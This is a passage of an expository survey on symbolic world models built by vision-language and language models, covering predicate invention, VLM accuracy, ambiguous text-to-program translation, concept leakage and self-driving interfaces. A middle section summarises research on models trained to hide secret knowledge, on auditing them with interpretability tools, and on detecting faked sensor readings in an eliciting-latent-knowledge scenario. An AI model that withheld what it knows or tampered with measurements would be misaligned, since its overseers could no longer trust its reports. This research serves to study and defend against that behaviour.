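If the fingers are open, the answer is no, and anyone can read why. Otherwise the last line passes the question to a VLM. Other predicates need no VLM because they follow from earlier answers. For instance, a block is clear if no other block is on it.

VisualPredicator learns without demonstrations. It starts with almost empty rules, makes plans with them and records which skills succeed and which fail. A VLM then compares states in which a skill worked with states in which it failed, or pictures from before and after a success, and writes predicates that capture the difference. The VLM also writes predicates that build on existing ones. The system keeps a small set of predicates that best predicts when skills will work, learns new rules and tries again. In one run on a coffee-making task, the number of failed plans fell from 800 to zero after eight rounds, and the system kept 9 of 46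 candidate predicates. Across five simulated tasks, it solved nearly all test problems, about as many as a planner with hand-designed predicates.

Two of those tasks needed help from the researchers. In one, the robot had to learn that some blocks are too heavy to lift. Liang and colleagues made the heavy blocks look like metal and the light ones like wood. The VLM proposed the sensible predicates IsMetal and IsWood but could not apply them consistently. Black and white blocks also failed, but red and green ones worked. In the coffee task, the VLM could not tell whether a jug was full, so the researchers supplied that predicate. People had chosen or at least approved the words, but the researchers had to change the scene before the VLM could apply them. A successor, *ExoPredicator* (2025), deliberately simplifies perception to focus on more complex rules.

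A system can also repair its symbols when an action fails. *PSALM-V* (Zhu, Chai and colleagues, 2025) uses a model to write the initial symbolic state from images. Whenever an action fails, a language model checks whether an error in that state, such as a missing object, was the cause, and corrects it before the system revises any rules. Without this check, the system needed 287 steps instead of 158 in a simulated household and 928 instead of 135 in a simple game. The check can only find errors that cause a failure, so it would miss the case of the photograph in the vault, where nothing fails.

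### How often the answers are right

The VLMs in the two predicate-inventing systems are about two years old, and newer ones read simple scenes much better. In *SYMBOLIZER*, Azirar, Ajanovic and Blum (2026) gave three models a list of allowed predicates and three worked examples, and asked them for the complete symbolic state. A fixed format prevented the models from inventing objects or predicates. The table gives F1 scores for the predicates.

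| Scenes | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Mistral Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs of stacked blocks | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.883 |
| Photographs of cooking tasks | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.964 |
| Tower of Hanoi puzzle, 3D simulation | 0.950 | 0.763 | 0.841 |
| Simulated kitchen | 0.851 | 0.695 | 0.754 |

The kitchen is hardest partly because its objects are small and look alike. Facts that never change during a task also cause trouble, since the model has little chance to learn how to use them from a few examples.

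The best-known direct comparison with planning by a VLM alone is less favourable. *ViPlan* (Merler, Dainese and colleagues, 2025) tested two approaches. In the first, a VLM answered yes-or-no questions about predicates and a symbolic planner did the planning. In the second, the VLM chose the actions itself. Averaged over five open models, the first approach solved 46 per cent of block-stacking tasks and the second solved 9 per cent. In a simulated household, the first solved 5 per cent and the second 34 per cent.

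Accuracy on single predicates explains much of this. With blocks, the stronger models were almost perfect on `leftOf`, `rightOf` and `on`. In the household setting, even the strongest scored below 90 per cent on `nextto`, `open` and `reachable`. An episode can need up to 120 answers, and one wrong answer can ruin the plan. Even at 99 per cent accuracy, 120 independent answers would all be right only about 30 per cent of the time. If the VLM wrongly marks a precondition as false, the planner may find no plan, and if it wrongly marks one as true, the robot keeps attempting an impossible action.

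Azirar and colleagues' system, using Flash Lite, later solved 92 per cent of the simple household tasks and 40 per cent of the hard ones. However, it took the initial and goal states of these tasks from written descriptions, so the improvement did not come from vision alone.

VLMs also confuse which object a relation applies to. *EmbodimentSemantic* (2026) tests whether models can list the spatial relations in pictures of a simulated robot at work. One Gemma model scored 0.969 for coverage, which rewards naming plausible relations, but only 0.221 on F1, which also requires the right pair of objects in the right order. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model reversed the order in 28.8 per cent of cases, which is like writing on(table, cup) for a cup on a table. These results, along with those of the VLM whose positions were off by 236 pixels, suggest that models often choose the right word but apply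 it to the wrong objects or location.

All these scores measure agreement with somebody's labels, which are not always consistent. Azirar and colleagues found that one benchmark uses `clear` differently from one problem to the next, and Merler and colleagues found `clear` harder for VLMs than the other block predicates. If people don't agree on when a block is clear, a model can't score perfectly, and even a perfect score would not show that it had learned *the* meaning of the word.

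### Names with a history

The hopeful view is that a VLM's training text fixes much of what its words mean. The network that confused pedestrians with red lights had learned both symbols from one task, in which they had the same effect. A VLM has learned "pedestrian" from an enormous number of texts and captions in which people do things that red lights don't, such as wait, cross and wave. A confusion that suits one rule would fail in most other contexts. A model that has learned to predict human writing has already learned much about human categories, so *c* in the two formulas may be largely in place. The Spot robot's predicates carried over to new rooms and unfamiliar objects, which supports this view to some extent.

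In logic, a set of sentences can be true under many interpretations, and the sentences alone do not show which one their author intended. In a network, an interpretation assigns each word to some feature of the network's activity, and training does not rule out any assignment that makes the labelled answers true. Suppose a network has ten million yes-or-no features and people have labelled 20 frames. If the features were independent coin tosses, each would match all 20 labels with a probability of about one in a million, so about ten would match by chance. With 40 labels, almost certainly none would match by chance.

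More labels therefore remove features that match by accident, but not features that match for a reason. "The diamond is on the pedestal" and "this frame looks to people like a diamond on a pedestal" agree on every frame that people label correctly. *ELK Thought Dump* compares the situation with a figure from philosophy, the radical interpreter, who knows every fact that could settle what a language means but does not yet understand the language. The interpreter could check the word against the physical state of the vault. Developers cannot do this in the cases that matter, so they cannot train on such checks.

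A VLM's long training makes it very unlikely that its word "diamond" refers to eggs. That training does much less to separate being a diamond from looking like one, because captions are human labels too. People write them to describe what they see, and they would usually call a good fake a "diamond".

There is also some evidence that VLMs can do some tasks equally well without the image. When Merler and colleagues had a VLM plan directly and replaced the images with blank ones, success fell from 16 to 4 per cent on the blocks tasks but stayed at 24 per cent on the household tasks. For the household tasks, the model could rely on the text of the prompt and its knowledge of how households usually work. The test covered planning, not answers about predicates, but if the same tendency affected those answers, `open` would come to mean something like "usually open at this point in such a task".

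### Getting at what the labels leave out

If a network's features contain more than its labelled answers express, researchers can try to extract the rest. Most of the recent experiments use language models. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), researchers trained models to hide a particular piece of information, and a weaker model, acting as auditor, tried to discover it. The auditor did better when it received the output of interpretability tools, which examine the activity inside a network, than when it saw only a prompt and the response. The tools gave no help on the original model, which had no secret, so the useful signal came from the hidden information.

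That result shows that a network's activity can reveal information withheld from its answers, and that the overseer can be less capable than the model it examines. But the researchers could check the auditor's guess because they had planted the secret themselves. Nobody could check a guess about the undetectable copy of the diamond that way.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) uses no human labels. Its method matched or exceeded training on human supervision over a range of tasks, including training a general-purpose assistant. An earlier method of this kind, CCS, searches for knowledge using only logical consistency, for example that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. Critics objected that such methods often find other prominent features of the network instead of knowledge. One such feature might be whether a person would believe the statement, since human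 beliefs are almost as consistent as the truth. The 2025 result doesn't settle this objection for the vault, because researchers can only measure success on questions whose answers somebody knows.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes telling the model during training how reliable its evaluator is, from poor to good, and asking at deployment for the answer an ideal evaluator would approve. For a perception module, developers could mark each label with its origin, such as one blurred camera, four cameras, or a guard in the room. *E* would learn how answers change as the checks improve, and people could then ask for answers at a level of checking better than any in the training data. This works only if the model extrapolates as intended. A model that had learned to imitate each kind of labeller separately would not have learned how an ideal one would answer.

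Faked sensor readings may be easier to detect than hidden knowledge in general. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) argues that real and faked successes differ in structure, although it calls this view quite speculative. When the diamond is in place, many parts of the footage agree because they have a common cause, and a fake has to produce the same agreement by other means. A detector can look for this difference only if the measurement contains several pieces of information, as a video does. In the symbolic pipeline, `diamond_in_vault` is a single yes or no, so a detector would have to work on the footage or the features inside *E*, before the symbolic state discards the other details.

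## What changes when the input is text?

Often the only input is a written description of the situation, such as an email or a report. In the text version of the pipeline, a language model reads the description, chooses variables for it, and writes both the initial symbolic state and the transition program *f*. Some systems write the program in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which lists predicates and the conditions and effects of each action. Others use Python or a probabilistic programming language. When the input is images, people have usually chosen the vocabulary before *E* processes any of them, but with text the same model handles perception and chooses the ontology, and it can choose a different one for each description.

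### One sentence, two programs

Suppose a delivery company's system reads the sentence "The shipment was left with the guard." It may mean that the guard took charge of the shipment and locked it away:

```python
s = {"holder": "guard", "guard_on_site": True}

def f(s, a):
    s = dict(s)
    if a == "guard_goes_home": s["guard_on_site"] = False
    if a == "stranger_takes" and s["holder"] is None: s["holder"] = "stranger"
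    return s
```

It may also mean that the driver put the shipment down at the gate, where the guard was standing:

```python
s = {"place": "gate", "guard_on_site": True}

def f(s, a):
    s = dict(s)
    if a == "guard_goes_home": s["guard_on_site"] = False
    if a == "stranger_takes" and not s["guard_on_site"]: s["place"] = "stranger's van"
    return s
```

Both programs run without error, but they license different conclusions.

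| Question | Program with `holder` | Program with `place` |
|---|---|---|
| Can a stranger take the shipment while the guard is on site? | No | No |
| Can a stranger take it after the guard has gone home? | No | Yes |
| Who had charge of it? | The guard | No variable for this |

As with the diamond in the vault, an auditor could use the first program to prove that a stranger never gets the shipment, but the proof would be worthless if the driver only put it down. When a photograph is misread, a person can usually look again and see the mistake. Rereading the sentence doesn't help because it fits both programs, so somebody has to ask the driver or find a signed receipt.

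### Writing a model for each story

In *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*, Wong, Collins and colleagues (2025) built a pipeline of this kind to study how people reason about unfamiliar situations. It uses the language model Llama-3.1-70B to write probabilistic models from short stories about sports tournaments, and answers questions about the athletes.

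1. The model translates each sentence into a line of code. "In the first race, Fey and Ollie lost to Lane and Jamie" becomes a condition on a function called `lost`, which does not exist yet.
2. It describes in plain language which hidden quantities matter, such as strength and effort, and lists which depend on which. It writes eight versions, and a second prompt picks the best.
3. It writes the full program, which must define every function that the first step named.
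4. An inference algorithm runs the program many times, discards the runs that contradict the story, and takes its answers from the rest.

The first step already determines part of the ontology, and its output can vary between attempts. One sentence described Kay as not having had enough sleep and barely being able to stay awake during the race. In one attempt, the model created a variable for the lack of sleep and another for Kay's struggle to stay awake. In another, it created only the first variable.

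The later steps add rules and numbers that the story doesn't contain. One program multiplies an athlete's pulling strength by 1.3 after an energy drink, and another multiplies it by 0.7 after a shoulder injury. In tug-of-war, the detailed description given to some participants makes the winner depend on a team's total pull, but a background text that the model wrote for one match uses the average. If one athlete with strength 60 faces two with strength 40 each, the pair wins on total pull (80 to 60) but loses on average pull (40 to 60). The two rules always pick the same winner when the teams are the same size, so those matches can't reveal the error.

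Wong and colleagues compared the programs' answers with those of 78 participants who had read detailed descriptions, 80 who had read vague ones, and 20 who had read vague ones with an added comment by another person, such as news of an injury. The programs agreed with the participants about as well as the participants agreed with one another. Overall, the programs matched people better than Llama did, whether Llama answered directly or reasoned in words first. Their advantage was largest for descriptions with added comments, but that test used only nine stories.

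This is evidence that a language model can choose variables close to the ones people use. The researchers measured only agreement with people, so the result doesn't show that the programs were right about the athletes. The programs' answers also varied less than people's did. When the description of canoe racing became vague, participants' answers shifted noticeably, but the programs' answers hardly changed. A system like this may therefore settle on one reading of an ambiguous sentence that would divide a group of people.

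### Running is not the same as being right

A program that doesn't run is easy to detect, and *Agent2World* automates the repair of less obvious faults as well. One agent searches the web for background missing from the description, and another writes the program. One tester then writes small tests for individual rules, while a second tries out the world to look for faults such as unreachable goals. The agent that wrote the program revises it after each report.

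The researchers evaluated this on 103 planning domains with a reference program for each. With GPT-4.1-mini, 93.1 per cent of the programs were valid PDDL, against 45.5 per cent when the model wrote them in a single attempt. The average F1 against the references rose from 38.5 to 75.4 out of 100. Predicates scored higher (87.2) than action preconditions (63.7) or effects (68.2), so the system was better at choosing the vocabulary than at stating the rules. The researchers also trained a small Llama model on 1526 records of successful repairs, which improved its results by an average of 31 per cent over its earlier scores.

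But the testers work from the same description as the developer. If they also assume that the guard took charge of the shipment, the first shipment program passes all their tests. They can search the web to learn what guards usually do with deliveries, but not to learn what this guard did.

In *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026) asked five language models to turn descriptions into stochastic games, which specify the players, the states, each player's actions, the probabilities of what happens next and what each player can observe. The researchers had written reference versions of nine simple games, and each model attempted each of these three times. Of the 135 resulting programs, 134 passed a strict check that they ran and were internally consistent, but only 28 matched the reference structure exactly.

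The comparison does not depend on names. It first pairs up the players, states and actions of the two versions, then follows both for up to three steps from the start and scores how well the next states, their probabilities and the endings agree.

```
coverage  = match(generated, reference) / match(reference, reference)
precision = match(generated, reference) / match(generated, generated)
F1        = 2 × coverage × precision / (coverage + precision)
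```

Suppose, to simplify, that the score counted only transitions. If the reference has 10 transitions, the generated program has 25, and 8 match, then coverage is 0.8, precision is 0.32 and F1 is about 0.46. The 134 valid programs had a mean F1 of 0.366 and a median of 0.178. Djaffal and colleagues also scored the programs with a looser method that compares collections of features without aligning the two games state by state.

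| Model | Coverage | Precision | F1 | Exact matches out of 27 | F1, looser method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 8 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 9 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 6 | 0.82 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 4 | 0.71 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 1 | 0.52 |

Every model had higher coverage than precision, so Djaffal and colleagues conclude that the main error was added structure. In one game, Claude Opus 5 invented bids of 0, 1, 2 and 3, although the instructions ruled out invented bids. It produced 101 states, while the reference was a compact game with two bid levels. Such additions change which strategies a planner can find.

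The scores are low partly because the strict measure penalises a program for splitting one state into two, even if the split is sensible. When the researchers tried their scoring on ten hand-written models of very simple worlds, which should have scored close to 1, three scored between 0.68 and 0.78. The looser method roughly doubles the average for the games. The choice of game also affected the strict score more than the choice of model did, which suggests that some descriptions have several reasonable formalisations. This is still a problem for an auditor, because identical requests often led to different worlds. All three programs were equivalent in only 15 of the 45 combinations of model and game.

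The models made the opposite error on eleven open-ended scenarios about matters such as scarce resources and conflicts of authority. On the nine scenarios with complete data, four of the five models had high precision and low coverage, so their errors were mostly omissions. An automatic checklist of required and forbidden content passed all 135 game programs, so it would not have caught the structural differences. Djaffal and colleagues have designed a review by human annotators but have not yet run it.

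### The same story in another country

Another 14 scenarios depend on local customs and authority. The researchers gave the models each scenario with and without the country named. Naming the country changed the checklist scores by at most 0.019, but structural F1 fell by 0.144 for Qwen, 0.061 for GPT and 0.021 for Claude, and rose by 0.010 for Llama. Djaffal and colleagues also report a drop for DeepSeek, but they estimated its scores without the country from the other models' results. Each figure comes from a single attempt per scenario, so only Qwen's change is large enough to take seriously.

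In one case, a personnel robot receives an anonymous complaint about a manager, with no evidence attached. The researchers changed only the location label. With a label for India, Llama wrote a world of 8 states in which the robot could go from analysing the evidence to taking action in two steps. With a label for Native American communities in the United States, it wrote a chain of 16 states. The result of a safety check that measures how easily the robot can cause someone to be punished would therefore depend on a label unrelated to the content of the complaint. Procedures might differ between places, and the researchers do not call the change a bias until annotators have judged whether the scenario justifies it.

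### What someone said and what is true

Even if the model picks the right variables, text leaves another gap, because a sentence records what somebody said, which may be false. If the driver dropped the shipment by the roadside and lied about it, *E* can read the driver's message perfectly and still return a false state. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (Floridi, Jia and Tohmé, 2025) argues that language models have access to the world only through content that people have already written, which sidesteps the symbol grounding problem without solving it. The paper distinguishes claims that the sources don't support from claims that are false. A model that reports its sources faithfully can still make false claims if the sources are wrong.

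Wong and colleagues' programs treat the sentences of a story as facts. If a commentator mentions that Ness took an energy drink, the inference algorithm discards every run in which Ness did not. Their programming language can also express the more careful alternative. Here `flip(p)` is true with probability *p*:

```javascript
// The sentence counts as a fact
condition(with_guard)

// The sentence counts as something the driver said
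var driver_says_so = with_guard ? flip(0.95) : flip(0.5)
condition(driver_says_so)
```

The second version assumes that the driver sends this message 95 per cent of the time when the guard has the shipment and 50 per cent of the time when the guard doesn't. Suppose the guard ends up with 90 per cent of such shipments. After the message, the probability that the guard has this one is 0.9 × 0.95 / (0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.5), or about 94 per cent. Now suppose the guard's logbook has no entry, which happens 10 per cent of the time when the guard has a shipment and 95 per cent of the time otherwise. If the logbook and the message are independent given whether the guard has the shipment, the probability drops to about 64 per cent. In the first version, the probability stays at 100 per cent whatever the logbook contains.

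Language models don't reliably keep claims and facts apart by themselves. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that putting a false statement before factual questions cut Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 79.4 to 22.4 per cent. True statements also lowered accuracy, though by less, so part of the effect is distraction rather than belief in the false statement. Developers can reward true answers in training, but Friedl and colleagues point out that this works only for facts the developers can observe.

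Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and his colleagues want the training data to distinguish what someone has written from what is true. They propose a "Scientist AI", which would estimate how likely statements are to be true without pursuing goals of its own. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) illustrates the motive with the sentence "AI will never surpass humans". If the sentence occurs in the training data, that shows only that someone wrote it. A system that learns to imitate text therefore learns whether someone would say it, but users want to know whether it is true.

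*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* proposes that, before training, a program label every record as either a factual observation or a communication act. A factual observation is a direct measurement, the output of a computation or a proven statement. Everything else is a communication act, which records that a particular source said something at a particular time. For example, the Flat Earth Society claims that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward. The record "The Flat Earth Society FAQ stated this in 2025" is true, but the claim itself becomes a hidden variable whose truth the system must estimate.

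Whenever a record reports a claim, the system must include the truth of that claim among the variables it uses to explain the record. In the shipment example, it would have to consider "the guard has the shipment" as one possible cause of the driver's message. Users could then ask about the fact itself instead of getting a prediction of what a driver would say. Under the proposal, the system also should not confidently exclude the intended reading of an ambiguous sentence unless the data rule it out. It would have to keep both meanings of "left with the guard" open and give each a probability.

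The scheme does not guarantee that the hidden variable means what its words say. Bengio and colleagues argue that it will, because a single fact can explain many messages, measurements and translations, and a variable with some other meaning would explain them less simply. They present this as an assumption to test, for example by checking whether answers stay the same under paraphrase and translation. The argument is weakest where all the evidence comes from people who share a mistake. If the driver and the guard both falsely report that the shipment is safe, and the logbook contains the same lie, the most probable explanation may well be that the shipment is safe. The analysis also excludes data deliberately selected to steer the system.

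The 2026 paper contains no experiments, and it lists requirements for marking records but gives no finished algorithm. LawZero (2026), the Montreal organisation that Bengio founded to develop the system, announced in July that Nvidia had donated computing resources to train and evaluate its core components. In November, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* still described the system as under construction.

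## What happens when the human vocabulary is too small?

A state can omit a fact that matters even when every symbol in it is correct. Uber's software in Tempe had no goal to assign to a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk, and a better detector would not have fixed that. Developers who discover such a gap have three options, each with a drawback. They can pass only named symbols from *E* to *f* and lose whatever the vocabulary omits. They can let *E* pass other signals too, which improves predictions but makes them depend partly on something nobody has named, and the readable program was meant to prevent that. Or they can let the machine add its own symbols, which avoids the loss but leaves people to work out what the new symbols mean.

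### The cost of a missing symbol

Let *O* be the observation, *S* the symbolic state that *E* computes from it, and *Y* the outcome that *f* must predict. Information theory measures how much one quantity reveals about another as mutual information, written *I* and counted in bits. A basic theorem, the data-processing inequality, limits what the state can reveal:

```
I(Y; S) ≤ I(Y; O)
```

In words, no computation on a picture can add information about the outcome that the picture did not contain. The shortfall is what someone who already knew the state could still learn by looking at the picture:

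```
I(Y; O) − I(Y; S) = I(Y; O | S)
```

It is zero only if the symbols capture everything in the picture that bears on the outcome. Otherwise the best forecast from the symbols is worse than the best forecast from the picture by exactly this many bits per case, and no improvement to *f* can make up the difference.

Suppose a car skids exactly when the road is icy. Ice is visible in the camera image and occurs on 20 per cent of occasions, but the vocabulary has no symbol `icy`, and none of its other symbols is related to ice. The best forecast *f* can make is then a constant 20 per cent. A forecast costs −log₂ of the probability it gave to what actually happened, which is 2.32 bits when the car skids and 0.32 bits when it doesn't. The average is:

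```
0.2 × 2.32 + 0.8 × 0.32 ≈ 0.72 bits per case
```

A forecast from the picture would cost nothing, because the picture shows the ice.

The constant forecast is also perfectly calibrated, since the car does skid on 20 per cent of occasions. Comparing the program's probabilities with the observed frequencies will therefore not reveal a problem. But a planner that uses this forecast cannot slow down only for ice, so it must either slow down everywhere or accept the risk everywhere. To detect the gap, developers can train an unrestricted neural network to predict skids from the images. If its loss is below 0.72 bits, the vocabulary lacks something, although the comparison doesn't show what.

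### How "wet" comes to mean ice

Now suppose the vocabulary contains `wet`, and *E* may give it any value between 0 and 1. Labellers mark a road as wet if there is water on it, and ice is equally common on roads they mark as wet and on roads they mark as dry. The developers train *E* and *f* together, end to end, with one penalty for wrong values of `wet` and another for wrong forecasts. The training could produce this code:

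| Road | Label for `wet` | Value from *E* | Rounded to yes or no | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, no ice | No | 0.0 | No | No skid |
| Dry, icy | No | 0.4 | No | Skid |
| Wet, icy | Yes | 0.6 | Yes | Skid |
| Wet, no ice | Yes | 1.0 | Yes | No skid |

When rounded to 0 or 1, the values of `wet` match every label. Yet 0.4 and 0.6 now mean ice, and the forecasts are perfect. This code lowers the total training loss. Returning 0.6 for a wet road or 0.4 for a dry one adds 0.74 bits to the label loss, but this happens on only a fifth of the roads, so the label loss rises by an average of 0.15 bits while the forecast loss falls by 0.72. The developers would have to give labels about five times the weight of forecasts to remove this advantage. Even then, *E* could mark ice with 0.01 and 0.99, which would add only about 0.003 bits to the average label loss.

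This effect is concept leakage, in which a symbol carries information beyond its intended meaning. It differs from a reasoning shortcut because `wet` still separates wet roads from dry ones. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures it as the information that the graded symbol *ĉ* gives about the answer *y* when the yes-or-no symbol *c* is already known:

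```
leakage = I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)
```

*H* is the remaining uncertainty, in bits. In the example, someone who knows only whether the road is wet has 0.72 bits of uncertainty left, and someone who knows the graded value has none, so the leakage is 0.72 bits.

Leakage can make an accurate human correction cause a wrong prediction. If a person sees water on the road and changes 0.6 to 1.0, the warning about ice disappears and *f* predicts that the car won't skid.

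### Concept bottleneck models

Most of the evidence on leakage comes from concept bottleneck models. These models classify images and do not simulate anything, but they have the same two parts as the pipeline. One network turns the image into human concepts, and a second component computes the answer from those concepts alone. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) tested the design on grading osteoarthritis and identifying bird species, using concepts such as bone spurs and wing colour. A person can inspect the concepts, correct a wrong one and let the second component recalculate the answer.

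In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and Bhatt (2021) used tools that show which parts of an input a network responds to, and found that the learned concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the images.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that leakage can occur without end-to-end training. The task was to classify handwritten digits as odd or even, using only the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed all fours and fives from the data, so the correct label for both concepts was always "no" and was no help in predicting the answer. They trained the concept network first, without reference to the task, then froze it and trained a second network on its output probabilities. The second network was right 69 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.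 The probability that a digit is a 4 reflects how much the digit resembles a 4, so it contains some information about which digit it is.

In another experiment, the answer was "yes" if at least two of three independent facts were true, but the model received labels for only two of them. The third fact affects the answer only when the other two differ. A model given the correct values of just the two labelled facts can therefore reach an AUC of at most 0.875, where AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case. The jointly trained model reached 0.999 because its scores for the two labelled facts also encoded information about the third. Each score alone predicted the third fact with an AUC of about 0.75. Mahinpei and colleagues then added an unlabelled output to hold the missing fact, but after training, that output did not reliably represent it.

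*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) reports that restricting symbols to yes or no weakens leakage but does not eliminate it. By the definition above, a yes-or-no symbol that always equals its correct label leaks nothing, so it can carry extra information only through errors, which a check against labels can find. Leakage is harder to detect in numbers, such as the coordinates that symbolic states often contain. A shift of a hundredth of a pixel could signal ice without anyone calling the position wrong.

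For leakage to matter, *f* must also be able to decode the signal. A fixed program that treats `wet = 0.6` as a 60 per cent chance of water cannot use that value as a code for ice. Leakage becomes a danger when *f*, or a network that replaces part of it, learns from the graded values.

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace the problem to the training objective, which requires each component of the bottleneck to predict its concept but does not stop it from encoding other information. In the worst case, one component could encode the entire image and still satisfy the objective. They add a penalty that makes each component's value predictable from its concept's label. In the icy road example, this would push all wet roads towards the same value, with or without ice. The code for ice would disappear, and the forecast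 would return to a constant 20 per cent.

Leakage scores can be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs by how much more the predicted concepts reveal about the answer than the true concepts do. The ordinary concept bottleneck scored 0.052, two designs with richer concept representations scored 0.098 and 0.108, and a fourth, ECBM, scored 0.002. ECBM looks almost free of leakage because it predicts the answer from the image and not from its concepts, so encoding extra information in the concepts would not improve its answers. Each score comes from a single training run, but this explanation does not depend on the exact values.

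Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, studied models whose concept labels come from VLMs. These labels sometimes differed considerably from experts' labels. The accuracy of the learned concepts was also only weakly related to their quality on other measures.

### Side channels, for and against

Some designers give up on sealing the bottleneck and add a side channel, an unnamed path that carries information from the perception module to later stages. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that this is often right, because real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. When the list is incomplete, a model without leakage is less accurate and still cannot fully explain the correct answer.

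Espinosa Zarlenga tested this on a task of naming bird species from only 22 concepts. A model with 500 additional unnamed values was right 73.3 per cent of the time, and a leak-free model 47.6 per cent. The first model was trained with a penalty for wrong answers after someone has set all 22 concepts to their true values, so that its second component learns to rely on the concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga then compared the five inputs with the largest weights for each species in the two models. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same, about as many as two leak-free models share when they differ only in their random starting points. Without the penalty, the overlap was 2.0.

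A model can have a wide side channel and still use its named concepts much as a leak-free model does. This helps a radiologist who wants to give the model a hint, but it helps less with proving that a car will never skid, because the proof must cover every input to *f*, including 500 numbers with no stated meaning.

Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, propose a more direct measure. They replace the side channel's content with something that does not depend on the image and count how often the model's answer stays the same. Models trained only for accuracy relied heavily on the channel even when the concepts were sufficient, as in a task where the concepts were two handwritten digits and the answer was their sum. Penalising this reliance removed it without much loss of accuracy, provided the second component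 was flexible enough. A linear layer, which only adds up weighted inputs, cannot compute a rule such as "the lamp is lit when exactly one switch is up", so it needs the side channel to supply the combination. A readable program can compute any such rule, which favours symbolic world models because they need a side channel only for facts that the vocabulary omits.

The penalty can have little effect on accuracy even when the concepts are insufficient. Accuracy at judging from a photograph whether a celebrity is young was 84.75 per cent with the penalty and 84.94 per cent without it. The penalty also shifted the largest weights, many of which had belonged to unnamed inputs, to concepts such as grey hair.

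An average over all cases can still hide the side channel's importance. Suppose the road pipeline has a side channel that carries only ice. Switching it off changes the prediction from "skid" to "no skid" on the 20 per cent of roads that are icy and changes nothing elsewhere. The score is therefore 80 per cent, even though every skid prediction depends on the side channel.

Espinosa Zarlenga proposed two conditions for harmless leakage: the unnamed part must hold whatever the concepts lack, and the information about each concept must stay in that concept's own place. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) replies with a proof that a model can satisfy these conditions as closely as one likes and still make arbitrarily worse predictions after someone corrects a concept. This happens because the second component has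 learned how the model's usual mistakes go together with the unnamed values, and a correction creates a combination that did not occur in its training.

They also corrected concepts one at a time in models that identify 200 bird species from 50 concepts. With the penalty that Espinosa Zarlenga recommends, correcting all 50 concepts improved predictions slightly on average. But in 91.2 per cent of the sampled orders of correction, predictions were at some point worse than with no corrections. Adding a penalty for any single correction that worsens the prediction reduced this to 51.4 per cent and left accuracy at about 78 per cent. The harm was small. At the worst point, the loss rose by an average of 0.0054 without the added penalty and 0.0004 with it. But the harm grew as the concepts captured less of what the task requires, and people who oversee a system with hundreds of concepts will rarely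 correct them all.

### Object lists and learned features in self-driving cars

Self-driving car companies make this choice on a larger scale. Software like Uber's passed a list of classified objects from perception to prediction. Engineers can check such a list against the scene and use it to build simulations, but the list leaves out anything without a category. Companies can instead pass the network's internal features to the planner, or train one network to turn camera images into steering.

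Tesla replaced over 300,000 lines of code for city streets with one end-to-end network trained on video, according to the release notes for version 12 of its driver-assistance software, which customers received in 2024. Mobileye, which supplies driving systems to carmakers, has argued for keeping separately built components that engineers can check individually. Waymo combines the two approaches, according to its technical account from late 2025. The parts of its one large model pass learned features to each other, along with a structured description of objects and roads for checking and simulation.

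Waymo's researchers had already tried something similar in EMMA, a 2024 research model that receives camera images and writes the planned path, the objects and the road layout as text. Training it on all three tasks together made it better at each of them, so naming objects need not harm driving. But when a network produces the object list alongside the path, the list may be correct and still play no part in the decision, like ECBM's concepts. In a symbolic world model, by contrast, *f* receives only the list.

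Public comparisons do not settle which interface is better. A common test on the nuScenes recordings scores a planned path by its distance from the one a human driver took. In 2023, Zhai and colleagues at Baidu showed that a small network could score about as well on this test as elaborate end-to-end systems, using no images and little more than the car's own recent motion. The test therefore cannot measure how much information an object list loses. Accident records don't isolate the effect of the interface either, because the companies' cars also differ in their sensors, maps, operating areas and human supervision.

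### Symbols that a machine makes

*E* could pass new symbols instead of unnamed numbers. George Konidaris, Leslie Kaelbling and Tomás Lozano-Pérez showed in 2018 that the symbols an agent needs for planning depend on its skills. For each skill, the agent must be able to represent the situations in which it can use the skill and those that result. Two situations that allow the same skills, with the same results, can share a description.

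If the car has a skill "stop within 30 metres", it needs a symbol for the situations in which that skill works. The skill does not work on ice, spilled oil or wet leaves, so the car needs a symbol closer to "slippery" than to "icy". A car with studded tyres would need a different symbol. Similarly, a robot that can lift a cup equally well whether it is empty or full of hot coffee needs no symbol for the coffee unless its goals mention it, though people near the robot might want it to have one.

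*STRIPS-WM* (Ajith and Chamzas, 2026) builds on this idea to learn propositions from images in three steps. It learns from recorded transitions, each consisting of an image before the action, the action's number and an image afterwards. It has no information about what the objects are or what the actions do.

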